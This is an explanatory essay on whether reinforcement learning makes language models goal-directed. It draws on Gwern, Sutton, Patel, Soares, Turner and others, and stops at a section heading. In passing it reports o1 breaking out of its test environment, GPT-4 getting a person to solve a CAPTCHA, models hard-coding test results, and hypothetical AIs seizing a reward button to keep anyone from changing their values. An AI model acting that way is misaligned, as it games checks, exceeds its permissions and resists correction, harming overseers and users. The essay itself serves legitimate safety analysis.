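# Does reinforcement learning turn language models into goal-directed agents?

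## How prediction and reward train a model, and what counts as a goal

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it to predict existing text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat assistant, a mathematics problem solver or an agent that operates software. A growing part of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

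Researchers disagree about what this second stage does. Some think that rewarding a model for results gives it goals, so that it starts to choose actions for their effects on the world. Others think that reward mostly selects and sharpens behaviour the base model had already learned from human writing. The question matters for safety because a system that pursues an outcome will tend to work around obstacles, which can include human oversight. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the meaning of "goal", so this section explains both how models are trained and what counts as a goal.

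### Predicting text

Developers commonly train a base model on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more of web pages, books and code, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. It then makes a small change to the network's weights so that this token becomes a little more probable.

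The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose an opening continues with "tea" 70 per cent of the time and with "coffee" 30 per cent. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that puts 0.99 on "tea" has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is large whenever the text has "coffee". No term in the loss favours the more useful or more truthful continuation. One base model in Lambert's slides, given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", continues with George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, as a list in some document might.

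Nor does a guess ever alter the text. If the model puts 0.9 on "coffee" and the document has "tea", the next position shows the document with "tea" in it all the same. No output could steer the document towards something easier to predict, which is why Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel, in the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, that next-token prediction is not a goal. (When people later use the model to write, each token it produces does become part of its input. By then the prediction training is over.)

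A base model can still hold a good deal of information about goals. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it needs some model of what each of them wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make this point in *The Persona Selection Model*, where they argue that post-training refines one of the characters a base model can simulate, the Assistant.

### Scoring the model's own output

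Post-training often begins with more training on prediction, using demonstrations that developers have chosen. In RL, the model instead learns from text it has produced itself. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes this process in standard RL terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. Each token therefore becomes part of the state from which the model produces all later ones.

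In REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm for this, the model samples several responses to a prompt and each gets a score. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each score, typically an estimate of the expected score for that prompt. It then changes the model's weights to make responses that scored above the baseline more probable and those below it less probable. The score affects the model through this change in weights and need not appear in any text the model reads.

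In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, called the reward model, provides the score. Human raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. A score difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 that the raters would prefer the higher-scoring response. The reward model then scores thousands of new responses. Because it only approximates the raters' preferences, training can teach the language model to produce responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

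In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's output by comparing its final answer with the known correct answer or by running its code against tests.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary RL on language models as a decision process with one step, in which the model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a score. In agentic RL, the model issues commands as well as text. It searches the web or runs a program, the environment changes, and the model chooses its next action based on what it observes, which is usually only part of the environment. The reward comes when the task is complete, sometimes with smaller rewards for progress along the way. Unit tests can supply the reward, as in RLVR.

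A program that grades mathematics checks only the answer in the response, and a reward model also scores only text. In agentic RL, the score can depend on the state of a file system, a website or a simulated office after the model has acted on it, and this difference matters for the question of goals. Lambert dates the field's shift to agentic RL to 2026.

### The ideal result of reward with a penalty for drift

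Maximising the score alone has a known defect. If one response scores highest, the best policy gives that response every time, and the model loses the variety and fluency it learned from text. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that RLHF and RLVR share this objective and differ only in the source of the reward. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's own outputs, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old. The distribution that does best on reward minus penalty has an exact form:

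π*(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is a complete response to some fixed prompt, and π0(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The starting model may be the base model or one that has already been trained to imitate demonstrations. The reward for y is r(y). The positive number β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a large β keeps the model close to where it began. The function exp is the exponential function, and π*(y) is the probability of y in the ideal result. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, one computes the right-hand side for every response and divides each value by the total.

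Suppose a base model gives a common wrong answer with probability 0.7, the right answer with probability 0.2 and another wrong answer with probability 0.1. The right answer earns a reward of 1, and the wrong answers earn 0.

| Answer | Reward | Base model | Ideal at β = 0.5 | Ideal at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common wrong answer | 0 | 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.00016 |
| Right answer | 1 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.9998 |
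| Other wrong answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.00002 |

At β = 0.5, the right answer's weight is 0.2 × exp(2), or 1.48, and the two wrong answers have a combined weight of 0.8, so the right answer's probability is 1.48/2.28, or about 0.65. Raising it further would increase the penalty by more than the reward. A model that always gave the right answer would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of about 0.80, for a net score of 0.20, which is no better than the base model's. At β = 0.1, the penalty for drifting from the base model is small, and the right answer gets nearly all the probability. The ratio between the two wrong answers stays at seven to one in both cases because they get the same reward.

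An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, since any multiple of zero is zero. This is the mathematical basis for the view that RL only selects. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take the formula as a reason to stop using the language of reward-seeking in this setting. They treat π0 as a prior belief and the exponential term as evidence, so that the trained model approximates the updated belief.

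The formula supports a weaker conclusion than this suggests. Selection can make a rare response common. If only one response earned the reward, its probability could rise from 0.0001 to about 0.69 at β = 0.1. The formula also specifies only how often each output appears, not what computation inside the network produces it. And it must be modified for agentic RL when the environment is unpredictable, because training can change the probabilities of the model's actions but not those of the environment's responses.

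The formula also describes an ideal optimum, which training a real network may not reach. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Invisible Leash* that a real network gives every permitted response some positive probability, so "starts at zero" means in practice "too rare to turn up in the samples". An answer with a probability of one in a million has about one chance in a thousand of appearing in a thousand attempts, and training cannot reward an answer that never appears. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, one model in the study answered 12 per cent correctly on a single attempt before RLVR and 96 per cent after it. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both versions solved them all, which is close to what the formula predicts. Across all the study's tasks, however, a later version of the trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model had missed and missed 175 that its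 starting model had solved. Under the ideal formula, training never makes a right answer rarer, though chance in the sampling may explain some of those losses.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for such departures: the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and the optimiser may settle on a different one. His toy example has 27 possible three-token sequences, of which the nine whose first and last tokens match count as right. The ideal distribution keeps all nine in their original proportions. A model in which each token depends only on the one before it cannot represent that distribution, but it could have stayed much nearer to it than it did. Training at β = 0.1 put 97 per cent of the probability on a single sequence. Some recent training recipes drop the penalty entirely. All mixtures of right answers then earn the same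 reward, so the formula no longer defines a single ideal distribution.

### What counts as a goal

A world-directed goal is a disposition to choose actions for the outcomes they bring about outside the model's own text. A natural test is to block one route to the outcome and see whether the system finds another. Suppose an agent has to get a report to a colleague by noon, and its email tool returns an error. It might send the same command again and again. It might write that it has sent the report when it hasn't. Or it might put the file in a shared folder and leave the colleague a message. Only the last behaviour depends on where the report ends up. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its formal definition on a similar test. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would act differently if its actions had different effects.

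The test can be wrong in both directions. An agent that has the goal may fail to find the detour because it lacks the skill, so *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far a model uses the capabilities it has towards a given goal. A model could also take the detour without having the goal, by imitating the many people in human writing who get round broken email. An obstacle that the training text probably doesn't cover gives better evidence of a goal.

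Arguments about RL and goals often conflate three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that training rewards an outcome, which anyone can check by reading the scoring rule. The second is that the model behaves as if it pursues that outcome, which requires observing the model in many situations, including ones unlike training. The third is that something inside the model represents the outcome and drives its choices, which requires evidence about the network's internals.

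Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, have a term for each: the base objective, the behavioral objective and the mesa-objective. Their mesa-objective is somewhat narrower than the claim about internals above, since it requires the network to search through options and rank them by an explicit standard. Two of their examples show that one of these claims can be true while another is false. An agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to head for red things. In a building with blue doors, its behaviour then no longer tracks what the training rewarded. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, and a designer chose its shape for that result, but nothing inside the cap represents water or searches for ways to hold it.

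Behaviour alone therefore supports only the claim that a system acts as if it had a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) makes that claim precise by measuring, in effect, how well one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it maximises a given utility function. A high score would not show what mechanism produces those actions.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers could also decode the goal square's approximate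 location from the network's internal activity. Many mistaken moves were correct on the decoded map, which suggests that the errors came more from an inaccurate representation of the grid than from a lack of direction. However, they could not establish that the decoded information drove the moves. Altering the activity in a single layer, at the positions where they had decoded it, had no effect. The model's choices shifted only when they altered every layer at once, and then only at certain other positions.

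Goals also differ in how long they last. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) formalises agentic RL as a process in which each episode begins with a goal stated in words, and training maximises reward across the whole range of such goals. A model could do very well at this with task-bound goals, pursuing whatever the prompt specifies and dropping it when the episode ends. A persistent goal would shape behaviour across tasks, even when their instructions omit it or conflict with it. It would not require memory between tasks, because the model uses the same weights in each.

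Warnings about AI systems that gather resources or resist shutdown are most serious for persistent goals, though a task-bound goal can do damage while it lasts. A single transcript is not enough to distinguish the two. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) score model outputs for reasoning about such things as evading shutdown. They caution that a positive score does not establish that the model has an internal goal or that the behaviour would persist in other contexts. A better test is to change the instructions while leaving the model able to pursue the suspected goal. The useless key is a small example. Nothing in the task gave the model a reason to collect it, and Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model was drawn to it by associations learned in training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. The attraction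 persisted when the task changed, which could reflect either a persistent goal or a habit.

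## Why learning by acting is said to beat learning from data: Gwern and Sutton

The dispute over whether AI systems should act at all predates the language models that now act. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even a very capable AI could remain a tool. By his definition, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some parameter given the existing data. The tool then shows a person that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, and has no incentive to trick a driver into taking it. He thought programmers could nearly always separate calculating the best action from displaying it or carrying it out, and so could choose to build the tool, which was safer.

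This definition separates tools from agents only by the last step, whereas a world-directed goal concerns how a system chooses. A program that only displays text might still select the text for its effect on the reader, and a thermostat acts on the world without comparing any plans. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's related worry that a tool clever enough to be useful has to search through plans, and may find one that begins with acquiring more computing power. Most of the essay, though, accepts that people can build tool AIs and argues that people won't stick to using them.

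### The pressure to build agents

Gwern's economic argument starts with the delay a human overseer adds. Suppose a trading program takes one second to pick a trade and its overseer takes another second to approve it. However fast the program becomes, the pair can never work more than twice as fast, because the overseer still takes a second. Removing the overseer also speeds up the process more as the program improves. At the start it would make the process twice as fast, but once the program needs only a tenth of a second, it would make it eleven times as fast.

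In one of the essay's examples, YouTube replaced a recommender that predicted the next video a user would watch with one trained by REINFORCE, which took account of what happened after each recommendation. Gwern quotes the lead researcher, who called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said the system could lead users "toward a different state". The predictor gained nothing by changing users' tastes, but the new system could earn more reward by doing so. Training would make recommendations that changed tastes in this way more common whether or not the network represented anyone's future tastes.

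Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places. He also lists a 2019 report in which Eric Drexler argues that narrow tools will win economically.

The essay also argues that acting improves learning itself, even when the task is only to answer questions. Suppose a learner has to find the load at which a material breaks, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within one part in a thousand. If someone else picks the test loads at random, the learner needs on the order of a thousand tests. If the learner always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, ten tests are enough, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. In some simple problems, choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

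AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is the best-known case. It first learned to predict the next move in records of human games. It then played against itself, training to win rather than to predict moves, and rose from professional to superhuman level. Self-play took it into positions that no human record contained. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so their games don't show how to respond to them. Gwern notes that networks trained only on human games can fail badly against strategies too bad for any person to play. When an imitator makes a mistake, it reaches a position less like its training data, where it is more likely to make another, so its total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

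Go suits this method unusually well, because the program has the exact rules and can play as many games as its computers allow without harming anyone. The essay also uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's choice of which part of its input to attend to and a training program's choice of how large a step to take. The midpoint tester is an agent in that sense, but it has no stake in what happens to the material or in whether someone switches it off.

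### A short proof and its assumptions

Gwern also offers a proof, which the essay calls trivial, that agents can always match tools. An agent can decline to do anything except communicate, so every policy open to a tool is open to an agent as well. The best member of a larger set is at least as good as the best member of a smaller set inside it:

max V(π) over π in A ≥ max V(π) over π in T, if A contains T

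Here π is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. T is the set of tool policies, A is the set of agent policies, and V(π) is how well π performs.

The proof assumes that the system has enough data to learn where acting doesn't help, and a time horizon long enough for the gains from exploration to exceed the losses. If trying unfamiliar actions loses 10 units of reward and teaches the system something worth 1 unit a day, then an agent that explores with only a week to run ends up with less reward than a tool that never explored.

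The argument depends heavily on these assumptions. The inequality compares the best possible policies, but training on limited data may not find them. Gwern concedes that agents can need far more computation and calls RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". The inequality holds even if V includes safety, but developers train on a reward they can measure, and the policy that scores highest on that reward may do badly on V.

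The essay therefore gives good reasons to expect people to build systems that act, but much weaker reasons to think that a given training run leaves a goal in the network. A company can meet the demand for such systems by connecting a text predictor to tools, without any reward training. Gwern doubts that even Google Maps is just a tool, because Google presumably tests versions of it on users and keeps the ones that raise traffic and advertising revenue. In that case, the company's testing process does the optimising, while the route finder still just finds routes. Similarly, the "want" in the essay's title describes market pressure to build agents. Showing that training gives a network goals requires an account of what reward does to the network, such as Steven Byrnes's argument that reward produces consequentialists, systems that search for whatever brings about an outcome.

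### Agency from imitation

After seeing how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate an agent, Gwern added to the essay that imitation learning is itself a kind of RL, called "batch" RL, in which a system learns from a fixed record of actions without trying any of its own. Gwern cites Decision Transformer, a model that learns to predict actions from records of actions and the rewards that followed. When a user specifies a high reward, the model produces the kinds of actions that were followed by high rewards in those records.

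This extends the essay's warning but weakens the case for its emphasis on reward. If a predictor can learn to behave like an agent from records of agents, then withholding reward training won't keep it a tool. But agent-like behaviour in a language model is then also weaker evidence that reward training caused it.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, gives a different reason to focus on prediction. He separates intelligence from agency by comparing a pre-trained model to a forklift, which makes its driver stronger than a champion weightlifter but has no destination of its own. The driver might be a person, or an agent made by adding some RL or a prompt to the model. Barak doesn't dispute that agents are useful or that people will build them, but he thinks their ability comes mainly from prediction, because a run with trillions of training steps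 can't stop at each one to act and wait for a reward, whereas the text to predict already exists. He estimated that prediction accounted for 99.9 per cent of the computation behind models like GPT-3.5.

That figure predates reasoning models and agentic RL. A share of computation also doesn't measure influence over a model's choices. Barak's argument is good evidence that most of a model's knowledge came from prediction, but it leaves open whether a small amount of reward training could redirect the model.

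Barak gives a further reason to doubt that reward will produce long-range planners in other comments, where he observes that RL needs more and more special tricks as the time horizon grows. He expected a car that could drive itself from New York to Los Angeles to work through many short tasks rather than learn from a reward for reaching Los Angeles. Agentic RL partly contradicts that forecast, since it often rewards only the finished task, but it also partly fits, because the pre-trained model already knows many of the short steps.

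### Sutton's objection to language models

Sutton thinks language models lack goals, which Gwern expects AI systems to acquire. He defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, a definition he credits to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. In the September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that predicting text changes nothing in the world, and went on to argue that without a goal there is no right thing to say. He concluded that what a model absorbs from text can't serve as prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is an initial guess about the truth and the model has no truth to guess at. In RL the right action is the one that gets reward, so a guess can be checked.

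The argument works for base training alone. It is weaker once reward training follows, because the reward supplies the missing standard, and the model's earlier habits can then be judged by whether they help meet it. In the formula for penalised RL, the starting model is the prior.

Sutton also makes a more modest claim, which this doesn't refute. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers get locked into it and lose to methods that make better use of growing computing power. He made the same argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. One of his favourite examples is AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned without human games and played better. But Patel (2025) points out in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that AlphaZero also used much more computation, and AlphaGo was already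 superhuman. So human games were unnecessary in Go, but the comparison doesn't show that they held AlphaGo back.

Patel pointed out that a model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and suggested that it must have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton replied that mathematics is different, more like ordinary planning, and that there a model can have "a goal to find the proof". If so, a system that began as a text predictor can still have goals. But Sutton denied that this carries over to the physical world, where a system has to learn what its actions lead to. Unlike the result of a valid step in a proof, a customer's reaction to an email isn't known in advance. The goal he granted is also narrow, since it can end with the proof and need not concern anything outside the text.

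### Patel's reply

In October 2025 Patel argued that Sutton had distinguished too sharply between imitation and RL. He wrote that imitation is RL with episodes one token long, in which the model guesses the next token and gets a reward that depends on how well it guessed.

Whether that is exact depends on the reward. In the earlier "tea" and "coffee" example, a model that gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess does best by always saying "tea", whereas prediction training teaches it to match the 70–30 split. The two methods teach the same thing if the reward is the training loss with its sign reversed. Even then, the model's guesses don't affect what it sees next, so Sutton's distinction holds on this point.

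Patel's other argument doesn't depend on the equivalence. Starting from human text, developers have used RL to get models to win Olympiad gold and write whole applications, and nobody knows how to do that from scratch. He compares human data to fossil fuel, an analogy he takes from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Fossil fuel will run out, but no one could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. This answers the charge that text is a useless starting point, but it is little evidence that the trained model does or doesn't have a goal. Patel himself says that enough RL may not produce a coherent agent with goals.

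He also grants that reward carries little information. An episode may run to tens of thousands of tokens and end in a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit. If the model passes only 1 per cent of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits. This makes reward a poor way to teach a model new facts about the world. The lack of information matters less when the aim is to make one existing behaviour more likely than others, since repeated rewards for the same rare response add up.

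### Reward, consequences and learning that never stops

Sutton sets three conditions that can hold separately. A system must have a reward, the consequences of its actions must come from the world, and the system must keep learning for as long as it runs.

The second condition needs the most explanation. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), use the example of a cake. An expert can read a recipe and judge it, or someone can bake the cake and report how it tasted. Both judgements come from people, but only the second measures a consequence. The expert's verdict is what they call prejudgement, and it puts a ceiling on learning, because the system can't discover a recipe that experts underrate. (David Silver led the work on AlphaGo.)

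| Training | Reward? | Consequences from the world? | Learning that never stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base training | No, only a prediction loss | No, the text is fixed | No |
| RLHF | Yes, from a model of raters' preferences | No, raters usually judge a response before anyone acts on it | No |
| RLVR | Yes, from a program's check | In part: the check is real, but often covers only a final answer | No |
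| Agentic RL | Yes, usually for the finished task | Largely, though often in an environment that people built | Not usually |

The qualification about built environments matters to Sutton's side. Patel, trying to present that side fairly, calls RL environments playgrounds that humans have furnished to teach chosen skills. His later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build these environments to teach models skills such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. A simulated office responds to what the model does, but only in ways its builders thought of.

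Sutton argued most strongly for the third condition in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview with him and Javed, his former student and co-founder of the company Oak Lab. When an interviewer mentioned that chat assistants remember things about their users, Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." Javed, however, had no objection to training before release, and he accepted that two products from the coding company Cursor keep updating their weights, using large batches of data collected from many users. Updating a network from a single example tends to damage what the network has already learned, so Javed regards the gap as a problem of algorithms and not just of deployment.

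Sutton took a view more favorable to language models on this point in an earlier paper with Silver. They say in a footnote that a system may adapt by any means, including by responding to feedback within its context, the text it is currently working from. By that definition, a model that reads an error message and changes its approach is learning, although it loses what it learned when the context ends.

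The third condition also matters least for the question of goals. With its weights frozen, AlphaGo plays to win just as it did before. A frozen system may be unable to adjust when its circumstances change, which is a serious limit on its intelligence, but it can still choose actions for their outcomes.

Sutton described another shortcoming in the Sequoia Capital interview. He said that in games and mathematics people already know how each move changes the situation, and suggested that nobody in the field had built a system that learns such a model for itself and then plans with it. But DeepMind's MuZero, which his paper with Silver cites, learned its own model of Go, chess and Atari games and planned with it. In the interview, Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to models built from abstractions the system discovers on its own.

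### What Silver and Sutton propose

Silver and Sutton want agents that operate in one long stream of experience, act on their surroundings directly, receive rewards based on measured effects, and reason about what their actions will cause. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that won a medal-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks each step. It thus used human data as a starting point, as Patel had recommended.

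According to the paper, present language-model systems aim only at outcomes within the current episode, such as answering a question. The agents it describes would pursue goals over months or years and take actions that have no immediate benefit. For example, a user might ask for help with fitness. A second network would turn that request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the reward based on whether the user reported being satisfied. If this worked, training would reward something much closer to a persistent, world-directed goal than anything in the table.

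Silver and Sutton accept that such agents would give people fewer chances to intervene. They answer that people could correct a bad reward gradually, changing it when the agent's behaviour begins to cause concern, but they do not guarantee perfect alignment. This correction depends on signals the agent can affect. An agent rewarded for a user's reported satisfaction over several years could gain by improving the user's health or by influencing what the user reports, much as YouTube's recommender could gain by changing viewers' tastes.

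### Where Gwern and Sutton part

Gwern and Sutton both hold that a system learns things by acting that no fixed dataset contains, and that a system limited to human examples will miss what those examples leave out. They disagree about whether imitation can make a system goal-directed. Gwern treats imitation as a form of RL, so a model trained on the writing of people with goals may already have picked up some of their agency. Sutton holds that copying people who have goals does not give a system goals of its own. Gwern considers agents the more dangerous kind of AI but expects competition to produce them anyway, while Sutton sees learning from experience as the way forward.

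Neither Gwern nor Sutton compares a language model before and after reward training. If Gwern is right about imitation, a base model given a suitable prompt should show some goal-directed behaviour before any reward training. If Sutton is right, that behaviour should fail when actions have results that the training text did not cover, and reward should help most in fields like mathematics, where the result of each step is already known.

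## Whether reward training creates goals or selects a learned character

Gwern and Sutton give reasons to train AI systems by reward, but neither explains how reward would leave a goal in a language model. The usual argument that it does has four premises:

1. RL makes a model more likely to produce whatever outputs achieve the rewarded outcome.
2. A system can do hard, long tasks only by pursuing subgoals flexibly and working around obstacles.
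3. A model that learns to do this acquires a general disposition to steer towards outcomes.
4. That disposition reaches beyond the training tasks.

The main rival view is that reward selects and refines a character the model had already learned from human writing, and that any goals belong to that character.

### From approved replies to finished tasks

RL favours whatever achieves the rewarded outcome, almost by definition. How far this pushes a model towards pursuing goals depends on what earns the reward. RLHF rewards the kind of reply that raters like, and writing one seldom takes much planning.

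OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, changed what developers rewarded. According to the company's announcement, quoted in Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), OpenAI used large-scale RL to teach the model "how to think productively" with its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

In *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), the alignment researcher Abram Demski thought that training o1 with rewards gave up something valuable. When someone asks GPT-4 for a plan to make paperclips, it doesn't propose turning the solar system into paperclips. It had absorbed ordinary human concepts from text, and it more or less did what it appeared to be doing. Demski regarded those concepts as rough copies that might not survive strong optimisation. o1's training rewards any pattern in the chain of thought that leads to better answers,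 which might be sound reasoning or a private shorthand the model uses to prompt itself.

Nadav Brandes (2024), in *AGI with RL is bad news for safety*, distinguished RLHF, which mostly gets a model to use abilities it already has, from "open-ended RL", which rewards it for solving hard problems. He argued that a text predictor is trained only to predict the next token, whereas RL credits early tokens with later success and so rewards planning. RLHF also credits early tokens this way, since the reward model scores a whole response, but writing a hard proof requires planning more often than writing a pleasant paragraph does.

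One reader replied to Brandes that o1 had learned to reach correct answers, not to accomplish things in the world, so the usual worries only partly applied. Brandes agreed that RL on real-world tasks would be far more dangerous, and worried that it would soon be common. The reader's point is now much less reassuring, because agentic RL often rewards models for effects outside the text they produce.

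The replies to Demski also raised the question of how closely feedback constrains the model. He placed RLHF at one end of a range, with frequent feedback and almost no pressure towards instrumental goals, such as gaining resources. He placed chess at the other end, because a program that learns only from the final result is free to find any way to win. He thought o1 was a move towards chess. A critic replied that a chess program's subgoals are confined to the game, and that training on rewards that arrive only after a year or more of work would be too slow to compete. Demski had much shorter tasks in mind, such as complete formal proofs and text-based games, and he pointed out that language models deal with far more of the world than chess programs do. Agentic RL fits his description better than his critic's, since the reward often comes only after many steps but doesn't take years.

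### Long tasks and wanting

In November 2023 some people were asking when those who had predicted goal-seeking AI would admit that language models didn't seem to want anything. Nate Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the models were also bad at long projects, and that these were more or less the same fact. By "wanting" he meant only a pattern of behaviour in which a system keeps steering back towards some target despite obstacles. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

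Long tasks favour this behaviour. Suppose a project has 100 steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that ruins the project unless it is repaired. A system that can't recover from mistakes finishes about 37 per cent of the time. One that notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten finishes about 90 per cent of the time. If only finished projects are rewarded, training will strongly favour the ability to recover.

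Critics of Soares's post accepted much of this but thought his definition was too weak. A language model can already suggest ways around an obstacle to X, and if someone asks for Y instead, it will do the same for Y. A person can change what such a system "wants" by changing the prompt, but the usual warnings about AI concern goals that people can't easily change or even detect.

They also questioned whether a model needs training on long-run results to carry out long projects. A person could rate each hour of a six-month project by how promising the work looked. The model would learn to take steps that look promising to the rater, and no reward would depend on how the project turned out. Soares's defenders replied that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to write out a full plan, so something has to keep replanning. But a model can replan by working out again at each step what would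 look promising. It's unclear how much worse models trained this way would perform, and developers who reward finished tasks aren't using this method.

Long tasks seem to require something that keeps pursuing a target and recovers from setbacks, but that target could still be specific to the task.

The same problem affects a well-known use of o1 as evidence. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares write that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. They cite an episode in which o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. In that episode, o1 clearly got round an obstacle, but it was working on a task that people had given it. They also cite GPT-4, which came out before o1, finding a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA for it. This kind of resourcefulness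 therefore doesn't depend on o1's style of training, though that training may well increase it.

### Whether reward teaches a model to want reward

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained model won't necessarily want reward just because training maximises it. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward.

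Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, and those computations are about rubbish and bins. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does and could press it itself. Doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor, so pressing the button is a bad plan given the aims the robot has at that point.

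Turner argued that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, like the colour of the doors in the earlier maze example. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but it didn't produce animals that care about spreading their genes above all else.

Turner later limited the essay to algorithms such as REINFORCE, which adjust behaviour directly and don't plan by predicting reward. His argument is much weaker for a system that compares plans by the reward it expects from each. He also said in 2022 that he hadn't analysed what happens when RL starts from a pretrained language model. He had assumed that a system would learn about reward only after it had formed other values. In a later essay, he withdrew the argument based on this assumption, because a language model has read about reward before RL begins, so thoughts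 about reward can occur early and training can strengthen them. The model may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs seek reward. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce it spontaneously.

In the same essay, Turner distinguishes two behaviours that people call reward hacking. One is finding an unintended way to score well, as when a coding model writes the expected test results into its program. The other is pursuing the reward signal itself, as when a model rewrites the scoring program to output the highest possible number. His prediction concerns only the second, so the many reports of models cheating on tests don't refute it.

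Turner's argument is compatible with the claim that reward creates goals. The robot leaves the button alone because it wants the rubbish put away. Turner quotes Quintin Pope, whose conversations with him led to the essay, as saying that such an AI would probably want control of the button so that nobody could change its values. That is an instrumental goal of the sort that worries Soares. If Turner is right, people who expect RL to create goals should expect those goals to concern things that accompanied reward in training.

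It is hard to tell from training alone which motives a model has. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) that the rival predictions share a justification, because a model that wants reward, a model with a bundle of useful habits and a model with an unrelated long-term goal can all behave in ways that RL reinforces. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that motives which produce the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once people use the model.

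There is still some reason to expect a general motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and needs no extra reasoning to connect it to what training reinforces. It argues that the same is true of several closely related motives. *Physics of RL* formalises the effect of varied training tasks. If there are ten equally common kinds of task, a motive that helps in all of them is reinforced ten times as often as one that helps in a single kind. This assumes that what the model learns in one kind of task carries over to the others. But "find out what the prompt asks for and do it" is also useful in every task. Varied training therefore favours a general disposition, but that could be either wanting reward or following instructions.

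### Beyond the training tasks

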